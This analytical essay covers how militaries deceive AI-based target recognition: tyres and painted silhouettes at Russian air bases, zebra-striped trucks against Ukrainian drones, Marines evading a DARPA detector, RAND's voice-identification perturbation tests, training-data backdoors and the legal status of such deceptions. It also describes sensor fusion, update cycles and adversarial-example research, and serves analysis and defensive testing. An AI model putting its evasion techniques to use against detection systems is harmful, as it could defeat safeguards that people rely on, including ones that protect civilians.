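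In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as military confirmation of Russia's purpose. Her quoted words describe an effect on models but do not mention Russia's reasons. She did not give a success rate or name the models.

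Moore wanted soldiers in the field to be able to label new pictures and have a model quickly retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the opponent can put something other than tyres on the wings the next day.

Tyres hide very little of a bomber. Forty car-sized tyres would cover about 13 square metres, less than a twentieth of a Tu-95's wing area, and leave its outline intact. They are also hard to see from far away. By the formula used earlier for printed patches, the simulated drone camera would record a 65-centimetre tyre as about five pixels from 100 metres and less than one from 500. A missile's seeker may have a longer lens, but the tyres could still affect it only once it was close enough to resolve them. If the tyres work at all, they probably do so by breaking up the bomber's even surface, so that it matches the seeker's model or stored picture less well. Rubber that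 warms and cools at a different rate from the metal beneath it could have the same effect in infrared.

It is unclear whether Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June 2025 tested the tyres against machine vision. The country's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, including Olenya, and released video of drones reaching bombers, some of which had tyres on them. It is well established that drones hit aircraft. The SBU also said that some drones lost their signal and finished the mission along a planned route with the help of AI, but outsiders have not been able to verify this in detail.

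The attack provides little evidence for or against the tyres, whether pilots or software guided the drones. A human pilot watching video would recognise a bomber with tyres on it. Software that follows a planned route to a parked aircraft may not need to recognise anything. If the software did use a detector, its engineers could have trained it on pictures of the tyres, which had been public for almost two years. The SBU also chose which videos to release, and it would be unlikely to release one from a drone that had failed to find its target.

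### Painted aircraft and inflatable ones

Tyres are a form of disguise, which The War Zone interprets as an attempt to keep a target from being recognised. Russia has also tried to cause the opposite error, a false target, with decoys meant to send a missile into empty concrete. At Engels-2 it painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac next to the real bombers, and at a naval base it made a submarine silhouette with a fake sail, the tower on top of the hull.

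Using tyres and better silhouettes together reduces the difference between targets and decoys more than using either alone. If, in the earlier worked example, tyres lowered the target mean from 2 to 1.5 and better silhouettes raised the decoy mean from 0 to 0.5, the gap between the means would halve and both error rates would rise from 15.9% to 30.9%. Without tyres, the decoy mean would have to rise by a full point to narrow the gap as much.

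A flat silhouette has an aircraft's outline but no height, engines or shadow, so it should work best against a seeker that checks only shape. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, made a similar point in August 2024 when he said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He said a decoy now has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine of activity around it.

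Reports on the silhouettes do not describe any missile hitting one. According to The War Zone, Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, but most of Ukraine's decoys also have to deceive human drone pilots and analysts, so their successes would not show how a machine-vision system responds to them.

### Marines under a cardboard box

The best-known story of soldiers fooling a detector comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one covered himself with branches and moved like a fir tree. The system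 detected none of the eight.

All three tricks caused missed targets, and none required knowledge of the model's weights. They probably worked because the training images showed people walking, so a moving box or a somersaulting Marine looked unlike anything labelled as a person. A human guard would have been suspicious of a cardboard box with giggling coming from inside it.

Scharre heard this anecdote from a participant. It is good evidence that such failures happen, but it can't show how often, because it gives no false acceptance rate and no detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the system that day. The system was also a prototype after a few days of training. A detector trained on crawling, crouching and partly hidden people might have caught most of the same Marines.

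### Zebra stripes on trucks

The most recent attempt has the clearest stated purpose. In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian Kamaz and Ural trucks covered in black-and-white patterns. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana (2026), quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". This is not an official explanation from the Russian army, but nobody had offered even an unofficial one for the tyres.

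In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) describes two paint designs, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both extend over the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from the paint the Royal Navy used on its ships from 1917 to make their course, speed and range harder to judge through a periscope.

Ukraine was using drones such as the American-made Hornet against supply vehicles far behind the front, up to 200 kilometres away. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report, cites the monitoring group Tochnyi, which located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. It describes the Hornet as trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, an operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it, which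 could allow one person to supervise several drones.

Two engineers told RFE/RL that the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expects a detector to do worse on patterns missing from its training images. He added that designers must keep a military detector narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. On roads that soldiers and civilians share, this caution protects civilians but also makes disguise easier, because a detector strict enough to reject every unfamiliar vehicle will also reject a familiar truck in unfamiliar paint.

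Digital tests of patches and decals give mixed evidence on unoptimised patterns. Woo and Lee's random-coloured roof sheet caused much of the loss in recognition without any optimisation, while Shrestha and colleagues' plain decal had very little effect. The effect of unoptimised paint may therefore depend heavily on how much of the vehicle it covers, and the stripes cover nearly all of it.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. A person who sees a zebra-striped truck will recognise a truck, so the paint can help only before the operator looks. Newdick likewise suggests that the Russians are trying to avoid detection during the drone's search. Suppose the software flags 90% of the trucks it passes, the operator selects 80% of those, and half of the dives succeed. The chance that a given truck is destroyed is then 0.9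 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. If the stripes cut flagging to 45% and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 18%.

High-contrast stripes are a disadvantage if the operator watches the video directly, because they are easier to notice than dark green paint. Newdick therefore thinks the stripes are useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the trucks, even through a camera. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones but that AI will soon do more of the work, which would make such tricks more useful.

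Several experts doubt that the paint matters much now:

- Thermal cameras may not register the pattern. Newdick expects longer infrared wavelengths to be affected least, and an analyst quoted by RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, asks whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.
- Engineers can retrain the model. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images of painted trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. The swirls may already be such a change.
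- Drones could learn to hunt for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, also reports that some analysts call the stripes practically pointless, because the original dazzle paint deceived optical rangefinders and machine vision works on different principles. This is a weaker objection, because Humphreys' explanation doesn't involve rangefinders and requires only that the vehicle look unlike the training images.

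A drone trained to treat stripes as proof of a military vehicle would miss fewer striped targets but might attack civilian vehicles. A civilian truck owner in occupied Ukraine, for example, might copy the stripes in the belief that they protect against drones, and the drone would then attack the truck. Vesti.bg mentions that British car makers also often paint test vehicles in zebra-like patterns to hide new designs from competitors, though few of those will turn up in occupied Ukraine.

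None of these reports includes a measurement. Tochnyi's figure of 130 strikes covers May, and the painted trucks appeared only at the end of that month. Someone could film a striped truck and a plain one from a drone on the same road and compare a published detector's scores for each, though the detector on a Hornet might respond differently.

### A controlled comparison with voices

RAND ran a similar comparison with sound. Zhang and colleagues considered a speaker who wants a human ally to understand a message, but does not want an eavesdropper who intercepts it to identify the speaker with software. They used a published speaker-identification network and Mandarin recordings of 100 people, and tried four ways of altering the recordings.

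| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording stores the sound level. Cutting it by only 10% reduced accuracy significantly, and people could not hear the difference. The optimised attack, a faint noise calculated from a model's gradients, lowered the network's accuracy by 12 percentage points, while the sampling-rate change lowered it by 50 and required no knowledge of the network.

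The comparison understates what optimisation can do. Zhang and colleagues took an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed against speech-to-text software and measured its effect on software that identifies the speaker. The attack succeeded every time against speech-to-text software, in both the original study and RAND's own tests. In one example, a listener heard "we plan on retreating" and the software transcribed "continue forward". An attack optimised against the speaker-identification network would very probably have done better than 70%.

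However, the optimised attack failed outside the computer. When Zhang and colleagues played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, the noise this added made the attack ineffective. FAKEBOB, a later black-box attack by other researchers, succeeded over the air in 70% to 100% of tests, but such tests typically place the loudspeaker and microphone close together in a quiet room.

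The crude changes are easier to reverse, because the eavesdropper can reduce every recording to the same low sampling rate before identifying anyone, or train the network on many rates. They are also easier to notice. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the recordings by their main statistical differences, those with crude changes formed clearly separate groups, while those altered by the optimised attack were much harder to tell from untouched speech. The same may hold for vehicles, since a person would notice a striped truck but might miss a good printed patch.

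All four changes are meant to make the software miss its target by failing to recognise the speaker it is looking for. But a system that must choose from a list of known speakers may name someone else instead. RAND did not report how often the system mistook the speaker for a particular person, who could be harmed if the identification led to a strike.

### When a deception counts as an attack

False acceptances can kill people who had no part in the deception. If one side tricks the other's weapon into firing at a bystander, there is a legal question of which side was responsible for preventing it. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) proposes an answer under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

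Kwik calls the side that uses the AI system the deployer and the side that deceives it the adversary. Deception in war is generally lawful, so the deployer normally remains the attacker. An attacker must check that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and cancel an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. A party that is not attacking has much lighter duties. It must take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain.

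Kwik proposes that deception is itself an attack if the adversary intends the deceived system to harm someone or can reasonably foresee that it will. The adversary would then take on an attacker's duties.

| What the adversary wants from the deceived system | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| It fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| It fires on civilians | Yes |
| It wastes shots on anything at all | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
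| It makes more errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| It overlooks the adversary's forces | Usually not |

An adversary facing a swarm of armed drones that recognise tanks could hang up patterns that make the drones detect tanks where there are none, caring only that they run out of ammunition. It could expect the shots to hit soil in an open field, but some to hit residents in a town. Hanging up the patterns in a town would therefore be an attack, and the adversary would have to weigh the danger to residents first.

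Kwik goes further here than the Oslo Manual (2020), a non-binding statement of the law of war by an international group of experts. The manual shifts an attacker's duties to a hacker who interferes with a weapon and intends indiscriminate violence, but apparently leaves them with the weapon's owner if the hacker only foresees it. Kwik shifts them in both cases. He argues that even a careful deployer cannot notice many patterns before they take effect, so only the adversary can protect the civilians nearby.

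The lawyer William Boothby takes a narrower view, that merely deflecting violence from its intended object is a defence and not an attack. Kwik accepts this where the consequences are too uncertain to foresee. They therefore disagree about an adversary who knows that civilians will probably be hit but does not want it, because Boothby's test is intent and Kwik's is knowledge. Kwik's rule protects civilians better but places a heavier burden on the side under fire. It covers only deceptions specific to AI, though he mentions that Britain fed Germany false intelligence in the Second World War, which led German bombers to hit civilian districts. A reader could fairly ask why a false report and a false pattern with the same result should fall under different rules.

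Two kinds of tampering with training data also differ in how foreseeable their effects are. An adversary who corrupts the data to make a weapon more aggressive cannot know where or when the deployer will use it, so this is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes the model err when a chosen trigger is present. The adversary chooses when and where that happens, and Kwik considers this kind of tampering the most likely to count as an attack.

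On this model the tyres and stripes would not normally be attacks, since they make a weapon less likely to fire. Kwik notes that a broader reading could count a deception as an attack if it seriously harms the deployer's military capacity, but even then the adversary's duties would be light, because a weapon that fails to recognise its target poses little extra danger to civilians. The painted bombers at Engels-2 would deceive an ordinary image-matching seeker as well as a neural network, so they look more like a traditional ruse. A missile that hits concrete inside a military base is also unlikely to hurt civilians.

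Causing missed targets can also raise the question of perfidy, which means gaining an advantage by falsely claiming legal protection, for instance by posing as medical staff. Suppose a pattern makes a network classify soldiers as Red Cross workers. Kwik leans towards the view that this is not perfidy, because the law refers to deceiving a person and a machine only executes its program. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the false label and cancels the strike. By this reasoning, the human approval that Brave1 describes could make the same trick unlawful.

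Even when the adversary counts as the attacker, the deployer must monitor its systems, make them resistant to known deceptions and step in if they begin to endanger civilians.

Kwik concedes that courts would struggle to establish what an adversary knew or wanted. He suggests inferring this from the technical design, since a backdoor that activates at a chosen moment almost certainly did what its author intended. But the adversary can remove a printed pattern as soon as it has worked, and the deployer is probably the only party able to examine what went wrong inside its own system. An investigation would therefore depend largely on the deployer's records.

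## Three shared lessons: update quickly, combine sensors, test against countermeasures

Kwik's proposal would still require anyone who deploys an AI weapon to make it resistant to known deceptions. Several writers on military AI have looked to earlier wars for ways to do that.

### Who has used the precedent

Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare military AI with the radar and radio equipment of the Second World War, which each side kept finding ways to defeat. They conclude that a force had to notice quickly when the enemy had beaten a device, withdraw it, and issue something better. They expect both sides' AI systems to fail often in war, and the side that reacts faster to gain the advantage.

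A 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, draws instead on visual deception, such as dazzle paint and the inflatable tanks that misled German intelligence before D-Day. Its writer wants the US Navy to confuse image classifiers by painting its ships, including the decks, which drones and satellites see from above, and by fitting removable structures that change a ship's outline. The writer guesses that a classifier might have learned that warships have grey hulls and container ships have black, blue or green ones, in which case paint alone would be enough. The writer had no Chinese model on which to test this. Like RAND, the writer concludes that the side that updates its models faster wins.

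The writer also mistakenly says that nobody had published research on fooling radar classifiers. Zhang and colleagues cite digital attacks on MSTAR networks from 2021. The writer advises beginning in peacetime because opponents already train their systems on pictures of American ships, but a disguise used in peacetime would appear in those pictures too. For submarines, the writer recommends making false sounds only when necessary. The same restraint might suit paint, which is harder to remove than a sound is to stop.

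Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, are more pessimistic about the searching side, arguing that AI will help those who hide at least as much as those who search. Deception was rarely systematic in the past. British planners in the Second World War worked informally, yet they convinced Germany that the invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Machine learning could make such work routine. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fakes while another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by learning from the other's results. Geist and Blumenthal think a similar method could produce false sensor signatures of important targets, or confusing ones that neither a person nor a machine could interpret.

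They favour the hider mainly because it has better access to data. An army can measure its own vehicles as often as it likes, whereas its opponent has to work from noisy and possibly falsified observations. But a hider that knows exactly how its own tank looks still doesn't know how the enemy's classifier responds to it. The hider also has to turn a convincing signature in a computer file into a physical object or a transmission, and the printed patches lost much of their effect at that step. Fake radio traffic avoids part of this difficulty because it is already a signal.

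Later evidence shows that deception still works, but not that AI has improved it. In *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, Singer (2025) observes that militaries repeatedly tricked their enemies that year despite satellites, drones and AI. His example is Ukraine's truck-launched drone attack of June 2025, which hid the drones in closed trailers, a method that would have worked equally well in 1943.

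If hiding does get easier, nuclear deterrence could become more or less stable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's argument that better deception would keep a country from reliably finding and destroying an opponent's nuclear forces, so deterrence would hold. In 2019, he and Blumenthal had put more weight on the insecurity governments feel when they don't know what their rivals are hiding.

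### Updating after a deception

Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers would need days to weeks to develop a software patch or a new tactic and hours to install the software, and that troops would need weeks of training in any new procedure. They give no figure for how long it would take to notice the deception, saying that the time is highly variable and depends on luck, on how often someone spot-checks the system, or on statistical alerts.

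False acceptances are easier to notice than missed targets. An analyst who checks a tank the software reported and finds a dummy has caught the deception, and Zhang and colleagues note that such decoys also give the defender examples to train on. But in RAND's scenario, analysts review only what the software flags, so nobody opens the pictures in which it missed a disguised vehicle.

Suppose software marks 5,000 pictures a day as empty, five of them show disguised vehicles, and analysts recheck 50 at random. Each disguised vehicle then has a 1% chance of being rechecked. The analysts will find their first one after about 20 days on average, with a 37% chance of finding none in that time. Even the first find is weak evidence of deception, because a detector that normally misses one vehicle in ten will miss some anyway.

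If developing the patch takes another ten days and installing it takes one, the system stays vulnerable for 31 days. Halving the development time would save five days, while rechecking 100 pictures a day instead of 50 would save ten. In this example, spending money on noticing the disguise shortens the vulnerable period more than spending it on patching, and the difference grows as the disguise gets rarer.

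The German response to Window in 1943 may make quick recovery look easier than it would be for a deceived classifier. Window filled every radar screen around Hamburg in one night, and a good disguise is harder to notice.

Even a quick model update may not protect for long. According to Zhang and colleagues, updating a model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone has found it. The deceiver can then switch to another pattern, and as the filters for adversarial examples showed, protection against known attacks can carry over poorly to new ones. Whether the defender gains from this exchange depends on how much work each round takes. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the other side could spot each version within days. Someone stenciling patterns on a truck could keep changing them for much longer.

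A defender might also prepare replacement models in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting their training pictures into three parts, training a model on each and keeping two in reserve, so that an attacker who stole the first would have no exact knowledge of the others. Under a black-box attack, the spare models kept only 10% to 12% accuracy, against 18% for a network trained on all the pictures. They suggest the method only where theft of the model is likely. An army with far more data than one model needs would lose less accuracy by splitting it.

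They also tried shuffling the pixels of every picture in a fixed way before the network received it. An attacker who could not copy the shuffle had much less success, but accuracy fell by 20% because the network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels.

### Why a second sensor multiplies the work

Most countermeasures act on one kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed patch doesn't affect a radar or a receiver that detects the target's radio signals. Suppose a disguise gets a vehicle past a camera 30% of the time, and another measure gets it past a radar 30% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, the vehicle escapes both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). To escape both 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 95% against each.

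This calculation assumes that the system reports a vehicle whenever either sensor finds one. If it requires both to find one, the hider has to fool only one sensor, and the vehicle escapes in 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of cases. The table shows the effect of this rule for three independent sensors that each miss 30% of real vehicles and accept 10% of decoys.

| When the system reports a vehicle | Missed targets | False acceptances |
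|---|---|---|
| One sensor working alone detects it | 30% | 10% |
| Any of the three detects it | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two detect it | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three detect it | 65.7% | 0.1% |

RAND calls majority voting, shown in the third row, the most basic way to settle disagreements between sensors. It reduces both errors at once, which moving a single threshold can't do. But it helps far more against decoys than against hiding, so a commander worried about missed targets might prefer the second row and accept many more false reports.

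The benefit shrinks quickly when something defeats all the sensors at once, such as a concrete shelter over the vehicle. Suppose this happens 20% of the time, and in the remaining cases each sensor fails independently 12.5% of the time. Each sensor still misses 30% of vehicles overall, but all three now miss the same vehicle 20.2% of the time instead of 2.7%. Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each one's miss rate is unchanged.

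An opponent has good reason to look for measures that work on several sensors. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues described adversarial attacks as limited to one kind of sensor, but Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the Chinese army is teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them. This training addresses the difficulty that combined sensors are supposed to create for an attacker, though the report doesn't show whether it works.

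The software that combines the sensors can also be a weak point. Before comparing reports, it has to work out which ones refer to the same object. If two sensors each report ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them up. Efficient methods can find the best pairing for two sensors, but a third sensor raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one. Programs therefore use approximations, and Geist and Blumenthal expect deceivers to exploit the cases where these go wrong. They add that current methods work fairly well with little noise and clutter and much worse otherwise. Decoys would therefore do harm just by adding objects, even if none closely resembled a target.

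### What happened in the Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues' example of failed sensor fusion is a road accident on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their account follows the 2019 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

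In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software reclassified the woman at least six times. After each change, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. Whenever it classified her as "other", it assumed she was standing still. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the car hit her. When the software identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

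A short record would have been enough for such a prediction. If a person is 6 metres from a car's path and half a second later is 5.3 metres away, she is moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in just under four seconds. The second position alone is compatible with any speed, including zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote would have failed because two of the three sensor systems did not detect the woman correctly. A case that is unusual for one sensor may be unusual for the others. From their description, however, the software apparently used whichever sensor was reporting instead of combining them, so the crash doesn't test a voting system. It does show the danger of discarding an object's earlier positions. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions when an object's classification changed, and the investigators reported that this version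 would have avoided the collision.

Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but an attacker could exploit software built this way without hiding anything. A pattern that made the label switch back and forth would keep erasing the record, and the system might never establish a track.

Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a running model of the objects around it and matches each new detection to one of them by position, whatever its current label. That would defeat attacks that make the label flicker. But attackers can exploit memory too, as jammers do when they lead a range gate away in small steps. A system that relies more on past positions than on labels is therefore perhaps easier to mislead gradually, though it is harder to confuse suddenly.

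### Testing against an opponent who adapts

American policy already requires such tests. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for realistic testing that gives sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The wording doesn't specify how many deceptions testers should try or who decides what is practicable. A test planner who relied on RAND's view of patches on moving vehicles could therefore leave patches out of the tests, despite Du and colleagues' results.

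The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to stop or get operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the limits commanders intended. This helps when the weapon detects a problem, such as a lost track or an expired time limit, but a classifier that accepts a decoy with a high score gives no sign of a problem.

The number of decoy designs tested matters because the enemy will try many. Suppose each new design has a 5% chance of getting past a particular seeker. A test team that tries five designs has a 23% chance of finding one that works, while an enemy who tries 40 has an 87% chance. The team would probably report that the seeker is sound, even though the enemy would probably beat it. The enemy's advantage grows if it can also see how each design fares and improve the next one.

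Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to reproduce published attacks in simulation or with real objects to learn which ones matter. They reproduced many themselves but failed with others, and suspect that some published results were cherry-picked. They may be right, but an attack can also fail because the attempt was weak, as happened with the broken defences. A failure is therefore more convincing when it comes from a team whose job is to make the attack succeed.

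DARPA's GARD programme, which began around 2020, produced shared tools for testing defences against adversarial examples. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER, a programme to build a team that would attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and assess how they hold up. SABER's stated aim is close to what the directive calls for, because the team would attack whole systems and could change its methods as it learned.

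The Uber car was on a test loop that it and its operator had driven before. Repeated drives over the same route reveal little about how a car will handle a person with a bicycle crossing away from the crosswalk, just as repeated trials against the same decoys reveal little about how a seeker will handle new ones.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 version as still current in June. The order to update it mentions AI's rapidly changing capabilities and respect for the chain of command, but not countermeasures, so the new text could strengthen, keep or weaken the testing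 requirement. A law firm's summary on Mondaq says that the memorandum also requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability, but a system can be reliable in ordinary use and still fail against someone who is trying to fool it.

Changes in targeting could make undetected weaknesses more dangerous. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, humans initiate those actions. Someone who must approve a strike has a chance to look at the picture and recognize a dummy, but someone who only monitors has to notice the mistake in time to stop it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

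### Fast updates and slow tests

Quick updates conflict with testing because every update produces an untested model. RAND's estimate of a few hours covers installing the software. If a proper trial against decoys takes a month, the army can either wait and stay vulnerable or install the new model without knowing whether it now misses ordinary targets. Engineers can shorten the wait by keeping a library of past deceptions and automatically testing each new model against them. This would show whether an update had made the model vulnerable to an old deception again, but not how the model would handle a new one.

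MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in force since 8 September 2026, that require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The rules also require a record of the models and significant datasets that developers used to generate or test software. As MeriTalk describes them, the rules concern code, and they may not cover a classifier's retrained weights, which no reviewer can read line by line.

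ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* covers a memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and approvers must use existing test results from other services when commanders face "the same threat". This saves time when a second test would only repeat the first. But if a system recognises drones by their appearance, a drone the enemy has repainted since the test may no longer be the same threat, and the old result could be as misleading as the AIM-9P's score against American flares.

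## Where trained classifiers differ from hand-built rejection rules

An engineer who obtained the Soviet flares of 1987 could have compared their brightness and burn time with the limits that people had worked out for the AIM-9P's rejection rule, and seen why the missile followed the flares. If a drone's classifier mistakes a repainted truck for a bus, its engineer can examine the picture and every weight in the network and still not know why, because the classifier's boundary came from training.

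### Features that nobody chose

The designers of two-colour seekers had a physical reason to trust their comparison of two wavelength bands, since conventional flares burn hotter than engines. Training a classifier strengthens any pattern that helps predict the labels on the training pictures, whether or not there is a physical reason to trust it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of the patterns trained classifiers learn predict well but are easy to alter. They define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture x into a number f(x). The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over many pictures is above zero, meaning its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent has changed every picture in the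 most harmful way allowed. A fragile feature is useful on unaltered pictures but not under attack.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether ordinary networks rely on fragile features by using a training collection that looked wrongly labelled. The researchers slightly changed CIFAR-10 photographs until an ordinary network assigned each one to another class, then stored it under that wrong label. A person might see a dog labelled as a cat. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

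| Training pictures | Accuracy on untouched photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, each class always moved to the same wrong class | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The last experimental row is the most informative because every visible clue in that training set pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from it what dogs look like would have called real dogs cats. The trained network still scored far above chance, so the slight changes to the images must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In the random version, a few visible clues could have helped the network.

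Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns carry much real information. They trained networks by three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then fitted a simple classifier on top. With the method that did worst, CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to fragile features gave 31% of the accuracy of ordinary pictures, while pictures reduced to robust features gave 79%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. An army that trains on labelled pictures in the usual way will still have a network that learns these shortcuts, but the findings suggest running a second model trained by another method.

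Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training gave a fairly robust network once they had removed fragile features from the training pictures, but this result has been harder to reproduce. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, their network kept 2.0% accuracy against changes of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They think the cleaned pictures still contained fragile features.

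Crawford and colleagues also separate attacks that use patterns in the data from those that exploit a quirk of one trained network. They retrained the network four times from different random starting weights. If an altered picture changed the new networks' answers too, they concluded that it used a pattern they had all learned from the data. Small alterations often exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data.

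The researchers flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the altered pictures and shifted their colours. Ordinary attack pictures still received the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Pictures designed to deceive only one network received it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A moving camera changes a view in similar ways, so an attack that relies on one network's quirk would probably not last long outdoors. An attack that survives is more likely to use a pattern that the enemy's other models have also learned.

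Researchers have not settled on why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to the way networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap, and an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features so that their overlaps add up to a large error in the one that matters. In small models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence from a real image network is indirect because nobody can yet adjust the overlap in one and measure the effect. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a more mixed account, in which some fragile features are tied to features that people recognise and others are accidents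 of the data set. The grass around the MSTAR vehicles would be an accident of this kind.

Hand-built rules also rely on fragile features. Tracking the brightest hot object was a good way to follow an aircraft until it dropped a flare, and selecting small objects rejected clouds but not flares. The engineers who wrote these rules, however, knew which features they relied on, so they could guess how an opponent would exploit them. The owner of a network usually has to find such features by experiment, as Shaya did by blanking out the vehicles.

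### Two inputs and ten thousand

A two-colour seeker compares two numbers, while an image network may receive hundreds of thousands. The weighted sum used earlier to explain adversarial examples also shows the effect of this difference. Suppose the weights are all equal and their squares add up to 1. Random noise of a given strength then disturbs the score by the same amount however many inputs there are, so a system with two inputs and one with 10,000 would appear equally steady in a noise test.

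Now let an opponent shift every input by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. With 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 and the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0

With two inputs, each weight is about 0.707 and the score falls by

2 × 0.707 × 0.02 = 0.028

The deliberate shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs, although no single input has changed by more than 0.02.

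Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as the main cause of adversarial examples and showed that the problem is not limited to neural networks. They trained logistic regression, the same kind of model as the one-input example trained by hand earlier, to tell handwritten threes from sevens using the 784 pixels of each MNIST picture. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after they made every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the range from black to white, choosing whichever change made an error more likely. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

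In one experiment, a neural network trained on randomly disturbed pictures still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, compared with 18% after adversarial training. Random disturbances hardly ever produce the combination of changes that an opponent would choose. An army therefore learns very little about how its classifier handles an enemy by testing it in rain, dust and poor light.

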